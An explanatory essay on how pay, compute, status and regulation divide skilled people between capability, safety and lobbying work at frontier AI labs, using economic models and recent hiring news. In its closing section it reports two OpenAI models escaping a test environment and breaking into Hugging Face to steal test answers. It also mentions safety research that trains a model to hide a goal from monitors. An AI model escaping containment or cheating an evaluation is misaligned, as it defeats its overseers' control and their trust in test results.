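# How incentives divide skilled people between safety and capability work in AI labs

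## Capability, safety and influence work, and how labs reward them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability, which few companies can afford to do. In *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*, the research group Epoch AI names the five developers with the most resources as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's xAI. It estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

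People who can improve AI models are scarce, and they can use their skills in different ways. Capability research aims to make models that can do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), testing, monitoring and safeguards. Influence work aims to shape laws, standards or public opinion.

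Economists call the way skilled people divide among kinds of work "talent allocation." William Baumol argued in 1990 that it depends heavily on the rewards for each kind. An incentive rule is any rule set by a firm, market or state that changes what a person or company gains from one kind of work rather than another. Examples include bonus schemes and laws on who pays for accidents.

### What the jobs involve

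An engineer on a pretraining team works on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. The duties in Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* range from debugging faulty hardware to designing experiments that make training more efficient. The engineer also adds features to the training code, such as support for longer documents, and responds to alerts on evenings and weekends when a new model launches.

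Safety researchers also build and run machine learning experiments, but for a different purpose, which Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) describes as understanding and steering the behaviour of powerful AI systems. For example, they might train a model to conceal a goal, then check whether a monitoring method finds it.

A Federal Affairs Manager at Anthropic leads the company's strategy on government purchasing and on appropriations, the laws that set what agencies may spend. Much of this kind of work is done in meetings. Anthropic's lobbyists met White House officials and lawmakers in both chambers of Congress in the second quarter of 2026 to discuss subjects including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

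That post probably suits someone from government better than someone from a lab, so it hardly competes for pretraining engineers. Researchers more often do influence work alongside their main job. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI staff said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

### Where safety and capability run together

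These definitions sort work by its intended purpose, but its effects can be quite different. A spillover is a gain in capability from safety research, or a gain in safety from capability research. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, which works well in a game that has a score. Nobody can easily write down a score for cleaning a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values. Their answer was to learn the score from people. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the better one. A neural network then learned to give every clip a number R, such that the chance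 of a person preferring clip A to clip B came to

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If one clip scores a point higher than another, there is thus a 73 per cent chance that the person picks it. The system trained to raise its predicted score while using new comparisons to keep correcting the predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

Five years later OpenAI's Alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently but often failed to do what users wanted. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate and then rank the model's own answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers that the second model predicted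 would rank highly. The contractors preferred even a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Some of this was plainly progress on safety. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But the work also made business sense. The final run of reinforcement learning on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. A manager who cared only about sales could have chosen the same investment. Obedience was also not always safe. When instructed to be as biased as possible,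 InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback, in November 2022. Within two months the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. People still dispute how much of that success came from RLHF. Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that imitating good dialogues would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had made it easy for anyone to use and because the public had missed the progress since GPT-3. A critic replied that RLHF deserved most of the credit, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as some $10 billion of investment. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he judged unsellable and which seemed to have been built without RLHF, though this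 relied on a guess about how Microsoft had built it.

In the 2022 experiment, people preferred models with this training. The experiment can't show how the market would have responded without the training, because OpenAI improved the underlying model and the way people accessed it at about the same time. Either way, researchers working on a safety problem had produced a method that any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had reason to adopt.

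Labs now routinely combine capability and safety training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a single stage of reinforcement learning in which models learn to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. An engineer who improves that stage may well advance all of these at once.

Safety tests have had the same problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of twelve tests of general ability into one score per model, then checked how closely safety test results correlated with it. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general ability. The ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the alignment measures were hardly distinct from them. A lab could train a bigger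 model and advertise its higher score as safety progress, the practice the paper's title refers to. The finding concerns the models and tests of 2024 and doesn't establish whether preference training also makes models safer.

Anyone who counts safety work therefore has to adopt a convention. Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it served both aims equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. On that basis, it put safety's share of its research compute (the computing power a lab uses for research and model development, as opposed to serving customers) at about 6 per cent in a sample week. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also favour a broad definition of capability work. They want to limit the computing power that companies use for capability,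 and would rather count some harmless work as capability than let a company escape the limit by renaming what it does.

### What a researcher gains, and from whom

Pay is the most visible reward and only one of several. Different people control them.

| Reward | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Salary | The company, under pressure from rivals' offers |
| Equity | The company decides how many shares to grant and when they vest (become the employee's own); investors decide what they are worth |
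| Research compute | The company's leadership, which divides it among teams |
| Publication | The company decides what may leave the building; outside readers decide how much it counts |
| Status | Colleagues and peers, inside the company and beyond |
| Sense of purpose | The researcher, though an employer can strengthen or spoil it |

Anthropic's American job advertisements offer $350,000 to $500,000 for the alignment researcher and $350,000 to $850,000 for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. The minimum is the same, but the maximum is 70 per cent higher for the capability role. This is only rough evidence of a pay gap, because the wider range may cover more senior people and neither range includes equity. Salary is also a small part of pay for the most sought-after researchers, for whom Curi reports total packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

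Compute is a reward because a researcher without chips cannot test an idea on a large model. Pretraining engineers get access to it with the job, and Anthropic advertises this, promising experience with "some of the largest, most sophisticated training runs in the industry". A safety team has to win its share from leaders who also need the chips for the next model. Publication, however, may be easier for safety researchers, because a lab has an obvious reason to keep a training trick from its rivals and less reason to hide a method for making models safer.

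A sense of purpose need not draw people to safety research in particular at a lab that presents itself as a safety company. Anthropic's advertisements for a pretraining engineer, an alignment researcher and a Federal Affairs Manager all open with the same paragraph about safe and beneficial AI. A person can take any of these jobs and believe that the work serves safety.

### The company's choice and the person's choice

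The number of people who do safety research at a lab depends on how many posts of each kind the company funds and which posts people choose to take. People who discuss talent often treat these two decisions as one, although they call for different remedies.

Suppose a lab funds 20 safety posts and 300 qualified people apply. Higher pay for safety researchers would change who gets the posts, but only a larger budget could increase the number of posts. If the lab instead funds 100 posts and fills 60, better pay or a firmer promise of compute could draw people from capability research. You can't tell from the number of safety staff alone which situation a lab is in.

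Some evidence clearly concerns the company's decisions. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety, which did not require any employee to change their mind about a career. The vacancies on Anthropic's *Join our team* page have included separate state and local affairs leads for the Midwest, the Northeast, the South and the West. These vacancies show where the company wanted people, but not who wanted the jobs.

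The two decisions affect each other when researchers are hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If so, staff preferences help determine which posts exist. But executives were also responding to political backlash and safety incidents, and an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, so it is hard to say how much of this shift towards safety and regulation the researchers caused.

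Governments and courts can change these decisions from outside. A procurement rule is a condition that a buyer, here usually a government, sets on what it buys and from whom. It mainly affects the company's choice, because a lab that wants the contract must pay people either to meet the condition or, like the Federal Affairs Manager, to argue for a different one.

A liability rule determines who pays for harm after it happens. It too affects the company's choice, because a lab that expects to pay more for accidents gains more from hiring people to prevent them.

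A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report facts about its models, risks, incidents or safety practices. It affects how the company assigns staff, because somebody has to do the work behind the reports. It can also affect which jobs people choose, because applicants can read the reports. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

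### Why the division matters in late 2026

AI models now do a growing share of the research. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

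About 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. A researcher who directs many agents can do far more than one who works alone, so each person's choice of problem now affects where more work goes. A lab can also expand its safety research without hiring anyone, by giving its existing safety staff more chips and agents, and this wouldn't show up in a headcount. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes that labs report how they allocate computing power, along with two other things.

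Labs have also begun to use safety findings to decide when to release models. OpenAI has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases. A lab with such requirements cannot sell its next model until someone produces evidence that the model is safe enough. This gives the lab a commercial reason to fund safety jobs, and perhaps to favour the safety research that gets a model cleared soonest.

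## What economists know about where talented people go

*Entrepreneurship* (Baumol, 1990) proposes that enterprising people are always present in a society, and that the rules for rewarding them heavily influence what they do. The number of such people varies somewhat between societies, but the rules vary much more. Baumol offered this to explain why some societies innovate so much more than others. He rejected the popular explanation that the spirit of enterprise comes and goes, which he thought left governments helpless because nobody knows how to revive a spirit.

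Baumol defined an entrepreneur as anyone inventive at gaining wealth, power or prestige. Some entrepreneurs do productive work, such as introducing a better machine. Others put the same ingenuity into unproductive work, which for Baumol mostly meant rent-seeking, or spending effort to capture existing wealth or privilege instead of creating something of value. For example, one twelfth-century mill owner went to court and won a ban on nearby mills driven by animals or people. Destructive work leaves society poorer, as when a baron takes a rival's castle by force. Baumol never drew a sharp line between unproductive and destructive work, and Henrekson and Stenkula (2021) note in *William J. Baumol* that later researchers often merge them. Society loses in both cases, because someone who only moves wealth around could have been making something.

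### Two histories of the water mill

Baumol's evidence is historical. In ancient Rome, a man of rank could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or politics. Cicero, who was known for his honesty, governed a province for a year and came home with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profit, more than three times what he once gave as the yearly income for a life of luxury. Trade and industry could also make a Roman rich, but they lowered his standing, and freed slaves did much of the work. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but there is little evidence that they used it much before the third century AD, or widely before the fifth.

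In medieval Europe the same machine spread quickly. People used it to saw wood, hammer metal and crush olives as well as to grind grain, and by the early fourteenth century 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. The Cistercians, an order of monks, built and improved many mills. They were often exempt from road and river tolls and from the tithe, a church tax, so they kept more of what each new investment earned.

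The comparison is useful because the Romans knew how to build water mills, so ignorance can't explain why they built so few, but several other explanations remain. Some historians point to the abundance of slaves. Baumol replies that slaves cost money to keep, so an owner who cared about wealth would still have gained from a mill. The monks may have built mills to have more time for prayer, and Baumol admits that they are the least clear-cut part of his story. He also chose periods that economic historians already considered revealing about innovation, which makes a pattern easier to find.

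Baumol thought his historical cases confirmed that rewards differ greatly between societies, but said they could hardly prove that behaviour follows the rewards. He seems right, because a great deal besides the rewards changed in the thousand years between the Roman landlord and the Cistercian abbot. The cases also can't be used to estimate how many people a given change in reward would move, which a government needs to know before it writes a rule.

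Baumol's practical advice doesn't depend on that number. He recommended changing the rules, because governments can do that much faster than they can change what people want. What looks like culture is also sometimes the effect of a rule. Baumol pointed out that a Japanese firm that wanted to sue another on antitrust grounds first needed permission from the Japan Fair Trade Commission, which rarely gave it. Commentators had often attributed Japan's low number of business lawsuits to a national dislike of litigation. Likewise, if a lab's researchers seem not to care about safety, the reason may be what the lab rewards them for.

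### Why the ablest people crowd into the same fields

Baumol did not explain why inventors and rent-seekers should be the same sort of people. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990), a working paper published in a journal the following year, offered an answer. A great singer has one obvious career, but someone with a quick mind and a lot of energy could get near the top in business, law, finance or government. Such a person will tend to choose the field where being slightly better than the next person pays the most.

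In their model, the owner of a firm earns

profit = s × A × F(H) − w × H,

where A is the owner's ability, H is the amount of labour the firm hires, F(H) is what that labour can produce, w is the wage and s is the general state of technology. Ability multiplies the firm's revenue but not its wage bill. Suppose an owner takes in 100, pays wages of 60 and keeps 40. An owner with twice the ability and the same staff takes in 200, pays the same 60 and keeps 140. Ability has doubled and income has risen three and a half times, whereas an employee with twice the ability earns only twice as much. The abler owner will also hire more people, which widens the gap further.

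Some fields reward talent much more than others. A gifted athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player, because far more people pay to watch tennis. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor can put one idea into any number of products. People must also be able to keep what their talent earns, which is difficult in a large team where nobody can tell who contributed what.

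Capability research at a frontier lab does well on most of these counts. An improvement to a training method benefits every copy of the model the lab sells. A safety method can spread just as widely, but customers will seldom pay extra for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was an exception, because people preferred the models trained with it.

The model also implies that able people crowd into the same field more than they should. When there are two productive fields, all the ablest people enter the one where firms can grow larger. Murphy and colleagues assume that each field's technology advances at a rate set by its best person, so the second-best person in the crowded field adds nothing to its progress but would have been the best in the neglected field. Real research doesn't depend on one person per field, but they argue that crowding would be wasteful under many other assumptions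 too. It would be less wasteful if people have aptitudes for particular fields or if able people do better work together. Both are probably true of AI researchers to some extent.

They then add rent-seekers, who take a share of every firm's profits. If rent-seeking offers better prospects than business, the most able people go into it, which permanently slows economic growth. If a government then reduces the share that rent-seekers can take, the least able of them return to business, while the most able stay because they have the most to lose by moving. So a rule change mainly moves people who were nearly indifferent between the two careers, and they may not be the most prominent.

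### Engineers, lawyers and growth

Murphy and colleagues could not measure talent directly, so they used engineering students as a proxy for talent that goes into production and law students as a proxy for talent that goes into rent-seeking. For 91 countries, they compared each subject's share of college enrolment in 1970 with economic growth per person from 1970 to 1985, controlling for how rich the country had been in 1960. They repeated the comparison for the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, partly because small countries send many of their students abroad.

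The table gives the estimated change in yearly growth, in percentage points, when an extra 10 per cent of a country's students study the subject. The "other causes" are investment, primary schooling, government spending, and revolutions and coups.

| Countries | Allows for other causes? | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | No | +0.54 | −0.31 |
| 55 | No | +1.25 | −0.65 |
| 91 | Yes | −0.10 | −0.24 |
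| 55 | Yes | +0.54 | −0.78 |

An extra half a percentage point of growth a year is a lot, but it corresponds to an extra 10 per cent of students studying engineering, which would roughly double the average country's share. Countries with many engineers also invested more and sent more children to school. Once these differences are taken into account, the estimated benefit of engineers disappears in the full sample. In the smaller sample it falls by more than half, to a level that chance could explain, while the estimate for law is on the border of statistical significance. However, adjusting for investment may go too far, since attracting investment could be one way engineers help an economy.

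Using student numbers as a measure also causes problems. The number of engineering students doesn't measure how able they are. Lawyers do different things in different countries, and one who drafts reliable contracts helps businesses to trade. Growth could also be drawing students into engineering, because the degree is more attractive where industry is already doing well. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the underlying cause, yet they conclude with more confidence than their figures justify that lawyers are bad for growth and engineers are good for it.

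### Finance after deregulation

American finance lets us look more closely at the effects of changing rules, because its rules changed a great deal within one country. Murphy and colleagues suggested that something like their model explained the rapid financial innovation that followed deregulation in the 1980s. When an industry suddenly offers more to talented people, the most able outcompete others for a limited number of places. They then improve the industry's methods, which makes it even more attractive.

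Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef traced pay and skills in American finance from 1909 to 2006. Finance employed unusually skilled people in complex jobs before 1940 and after 1985, but not in the more tightly regulated decades in between. Its workers earned about the same as people with similar education in other industries until 1990, but 50 per cent more on average by 2006.

This is better evidence than Baumol's, since skills fell when regulation tightened and rose again when it loosened. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because computers arrived around the time of deregulation and jobs in finance became less secure. The loss of job security explains about half of the rise in the pay gap. The pay figures also can't show how many of the people who joined banks would otherwise have become engineers or scientists.

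Pay is also only one of the things that determine which jobs people take. In 1960, 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, compared with 62 per cent in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* starts from the observation that inborn talent can't have changed so differently between groups. Many women and black men who would have made good doctors must therefore have been doing other work in 1960. The paper estimates that better matching of people to jobs explains between 20 and 40 per cent of the growth in output per person over those 50 years, depending on how the model is set up.

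### Dividing scientists between wealth and safety

Society clearly gains when someone stops lobbying for a monopoly and builds a better machine instead. Choosing between capability and safety research is harder because both can be valuable, so a society has to decide how much of each it wants. Two models of economic growth represent this choice by dividing scientists between research that makes people richer and research that keeps them alive.

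Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, starts with a gamble. Research will probably raise consumption by a proportion g, but there is a small probability π that it kills everyone who took the gamble. It is worth doing roughly as long as

g > π / (1 − π) × V,

where V is the value of a period of life divided by what a person consumes in that period. Suppose research would raise consumption by 2 per cent. If people value a year of life at four times their yearly consumption, they should accept a risk of death of up to about 0.5 per cent. If they value it at ten times their consumption, the limit falls to about 0.2 per cent.

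Whether V rises as people get richer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Economists measure this with a number, γ. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of extra consumption falls by about γ per cent. If γ is 1 or more, V keeps rising, and a sufficiently rich society should give up the gamble.

In the fuller version, research can also save lives, and a planner decides how many scientists do each kind. Safety research becomes less valuable as the death rate falls, because fewer deaths remain to prevent, but more valuable as people get richer, because they value each life more. β is the percentage by which the death rate falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. The planner keeps moving scientists into safety research if γ is greater than 1 + β, and out of it if γ is smaller.

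The evidence Jones collects puts β between about 0.1 and 0.3. Many estimates of γ are above 1.5, though some are below 1. With most of these values, scientists should be moving towards safety, and health's share of American research spending did rise, from about 7 per cent in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007. Jones doesn't treat this rise as a test of the model. Health research includes work on cosmetic surgery but not on safer roads, and its share may simply have followed spending on health care.

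Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, adapts the model to catastrophes that could end civilisation, including ones that AI might cause. In this version consumption itself creates danger. The risk of catastrophe at any time is

δ = k × C^ε / H^β,

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it. In an illustration, Aschenbrenner sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3. If consumption and safety both double, the risk then goes up by about 7 per cent. A society that keeps a fixed share of its scientists on safety therefore faces a growing risk, even though its safety research grows as fast as everything else. If it keeps moving scientists into safety, it can bring the risk down towards zero, provided that γ is above 1. And if ε is far enough above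 β, catastrophe comes sooner or later whatever anyone does.

In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk rises for a long time before it falls. Nearly all scientists work on consumption at the date that represents today, and the planner moves ordinary workers into safety before it moves scientists. This shouldn't reassure a lab that has few safety researchers, because Aschenbrenner chose the settings so that about 95 per cent of workers make consumption goods today, and the shift to safety then takes centuries.

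Both models are difficult to apply to AI labs because each has a single planner making every decision. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's paper treats policy on existential risk as one collective choice by the whole world. A lab keeps the revenue from a stronger model but would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has reason to hire fewer safety researchers than the planner would. Race models address this directly by studying developers who neglect safety in order to finish first. Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models can explain why safety research might become more valuable to society, but not why a lab would pay for it.

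Later models lead to different recommendations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing transformative AI at all. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that halting technological progress is not safe either if dangerous technology already exists. According to their abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing safety technology sooner and making people rich enough to want it.

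*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the problem to a single lab and divides computing power instead of scientists. The lab starts with 50 per cent of its computing power on capability research, 5 per cent on safety and 45 per cent on serving customers. In the models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, safety's share mostly grows as society gets richer. Gan finds that a lab should do more of its safety work early, relative to serving customers, because what it learns early reduces every later danger. In a scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to early safety work reduces the chance to 51 per cent. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but Gan's main question, where the extra resources for safety should come from, also applies to people.

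### An example with 100 researchers

Suppose 100 researchers can each do capability, safety or influence work equally well. The nth person labs hire for capability research is worth 10 − 0.1n million dollars a year to them. For safety research the figure is 4 − 0.1n, and for influence work it is 5 − 0.1n. The value falls with each hire because labs fill the most useful posts first. These numbers are invented.

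Labs hire people for each kind of work until the last person hired is worth only what they are paid. If pay is w, labs want 100 − 10w people for capability, 40 − 10w for safety and 50 − 10w for influence. The total, 190 − 30w, must equal the 100 researchers available, so pay settles at 3. The labs then employ 70 people on capability, 10 on safety and 20 on influence.

Now a government introduces a rule that makes every safety researcher worth $3 million more to a lab, perhaps by making labs pay for accidents that these researchers can prevent. Pay rises to $4 million, and the split becomes 60, 30 and 10. Safety gains 10 people from capability and 10 from influence, none of whom had to change their values. The labs also pay every researcher $1 million more, including those who don't work on safety, so they may well oppose the rule even if they share its aim.

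Suppose instead that the government leaves the content of the rule open. A lab can now gain more by lobbying for a convenient version than by making its models safer, so the extra 3 goes to influence work. Pay again rises to 4, but the split is now 60, 0 and 40. The safety teams empty without anyone deciding to close them, because even the most useful safety post is worth only 3.9 and its holder can earn 4 elsewhere.

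The damage can also reinforce itself. *Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?* (Minniti, Naudé and Stam, 2023) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu in which rent-seekers reduce what productive people can earn, which leads more people to become rent-seekers. Something similar would happen here if lobbyists weakened the rule and made safety work worth even less. But influence work isn't always rent-seeking. The paper also mentions Chinese entrepreneurs who helped other businesses by lobbying for market reforms, sometimes breaking the law to do so. A safety researcher who helps a legislature write a better rule would also count among the 40.

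### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that everyone can do every job, that the number of researchers is fixed and that people care only about pay. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes. Each cell gives the number of people in capability, safety and influence work, in that order. Without a new rule, the split is 70, 10 and 20 in every row.

| Assumption | Rule that rewards safety | Rule open to lobbying |
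|---|---|---|
| As above | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Only 20 people can do influence work, and they can do nothing else | 55, 25, 20 | 70, 10, 20 |
| Each rise of $1 million in pay attracts 30 more people | 65, 35, 15 | 65, 5, 45 |
| Ten people would do safety work for up to $2 million less than other jobs pay | 60, 30, 10 | 55, 10, 35 |

Skills are not fully interchangeable. Baumol compared the allocation of entrepreneurs to a jigsaw puzzle, in which different people fit different places. When the rules change, some people drop out and others come in, so a field can grow without anyone switching careers. If lobbyists and researchers are entirely separate groups, the rule open to lobbying raises lobbyists' pay from 3 to 6 and does not affect the safety teams. The rule threatens safety research only to the extent that safety researchers could do influence work. Capability and safety researchers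 can swap roles more easily, since both build and run machine learning experiments. In this row, all 15 extra safety researchers come from capability.

Training lets a safety rule draw fewer people away from other kinds of work. If higher pay attracts newcomers, safety gains 25 people while capability and influence lose only 5 each. But the newcomers may take years to arrive, and until then the result will be closer to the first row. Training without a change in rewards does much less for safety. If a university programme adds 30 researchers without a new rule, pay falls to 2 and the split becomes 80, 20 and 30. Only a third of the new people end up in safety, even if the programme's founders intended all of them to work there.

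People who accept less pay for work they value are easy to overlook. The ten in the last row fill the ten safety posts that existed anyway, so their convictions would appear to make no difference in a headcount. But they stay under the rule open to lobbying, even though pay elsewhere rises to 4.5 while theirs remains at 3. They would leave if the gap exceeded 2.

To make the safety teams larger without a new rule, more people would have to be willing to take less pay for safety work. If all 100 researchers would do it for $1.5 million less, the split would be 65, 20 and 15, with pay of $2 million in safety and $3.5 million elsewhere. But they would accept this difference only if they saw safety research as the more worthwhile job. Anthropic's advertisements present all three kinds of work as serving the same mission. If researchers believe this equally of all three, they will accept the same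 pay cut for any of them, and the split will return to 70, 10 and 20.

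## The contest for researchers: pay offers, resignations and petitions

In early 2025 Meta was falling behind the leading AI labs. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April, and in June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new group trying to build AI far more capable than people. Meta recruited researchers for the group from its rivals, and its offers led the labs to compete on pay.

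### Reported offers and actual pay

The most famous figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. Bosworth said only a few candidates for senior posts could expect such sums, which combined several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, wrote that they had not received $100 million signing bonuses. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Bosworth had an interest in calming the many Meta employees who had received no such offer. Beyer's denial is probably more reliable than either man's statement, but it covers only three people.

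Newspapers reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could reach $1.5 billion over at least six years if its shares did extremely well. Tulloch turned Meta down at the time. A Meta spokesman called the description of the package inaccurate and ridiculous.

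These sums cover several years, include a lot of stock and can depend on the share price. The figures come from people who described the offers to reporters, and companies rarely have to disclose what an individual researcher earns. Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year, more than 70 times the highest salary in Anthropic's advertisement for a pretraining engineer. But the advertised salary leaves out equity, so the real pay gap between a star and a well-paid engineer is smaller.

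Meta also tried to buy whole companies. According to Verdict, it failed to acquire Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever launched in 2024. Safe Superintelligence's co-founder Daniel Gross still joined Meta in June 2025, and Tulloch followed in October. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion before it had a product, largely because Murati had brought about 20 people with her from OpenAI. Two of its leaders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The money mostly changed which company researchers worked for and had little effect on the kind of work they did.

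Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, responded by telling staff that the company was adjusting pay. He wrote that he felt as if someone had broken into their home. In December 2025 OpenAI also dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before any equity vested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match individual offers. He thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had happened to pick that person.

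Vesting terms affect resignations as well as recruitment, because the more a lab pays in unvested shares, the more a researcher loses by leaving on principle. If a $250 million package vested evenly over four years, someone who resigned after one year would give up $187.5 million.

The invented example of 100 researchers shows how a pay war could shrink safety teams. The researchers start out split 70, 10 and 20 between capability, safety and influence work. If every capability researcher becomes worth $3 million more to the labs, pay rises from $3 million to $4 million and the split becomes 90, 0 and 10. The real effect was surely milder, because the biggest offers went to very few people and some safety researchers will accept lower pay to do safety work. Most of the best-known moves of 2025 were also from one capability job to another, so they are poor evidence that the pay war drained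 safety teams.

### What other employers can offer

Anthropic's advertisements for alignment and pretraining jobs are only rough evidence of a pay gap within the lab. A proper comparison would need pay records, including equity, for people of similar seniority on both kinds of team.

The pay gap between labs and governments is much clearer. The general pay scale for American federal employees topped out at $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic's minimum for either research job is $350,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised technical posts that year at up to £145,000 and needed a special allowance on top of civil service pay to reach that. A government that wants its own experts to check a lab's claims must therefore find people willing to earn far less than the lab would pay them.

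Universities have been losing people for longer. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, and about 42 per cent stayed in academia. By 2022 the shares were 71 and 20 per cent. These figures cover only new graduates and don't separate safety from capability work, so they don't show how many professors have left or what those professors do now.

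Some professors have left for the labs too. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) describes friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas. Frazier and Chandar worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Pay is only part of the attraction, since a university that matched the salary still couldn't offer the same tools. Lab researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public, and the median researcher at OpenAI has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labour.

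A lab can share some of these advantages with people it doesn't employ. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic agreed to give "employee-like access" to its systems to the staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the access includes hardware, office space and internal tools, but Anthropic's employees are not to share the designs of its models. Deals like this make independent safety work more attractive without raising salaries.

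### A petition that executives signed too

Researchers who are hard to replace can ask for more than money. Curi describes largely permissive policies that let them praise their own work, insult rivals and give their views on the AI race on the social network X. They have also organised across companies. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI publicly backed the limits Anthropic wanted on military and surveillance uses of AI in February 2026.

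A much larger petition followed in July. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes how staff responded with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand them.

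*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list of signatories, made on the day of publication, with 1,134 entries. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Several worked on pretraining, so the concern reached beyond safety teams. But the list also includes recruiters and sales staff, whom a lab can replace more easily, so the total overstates how many scarce researchers signed.

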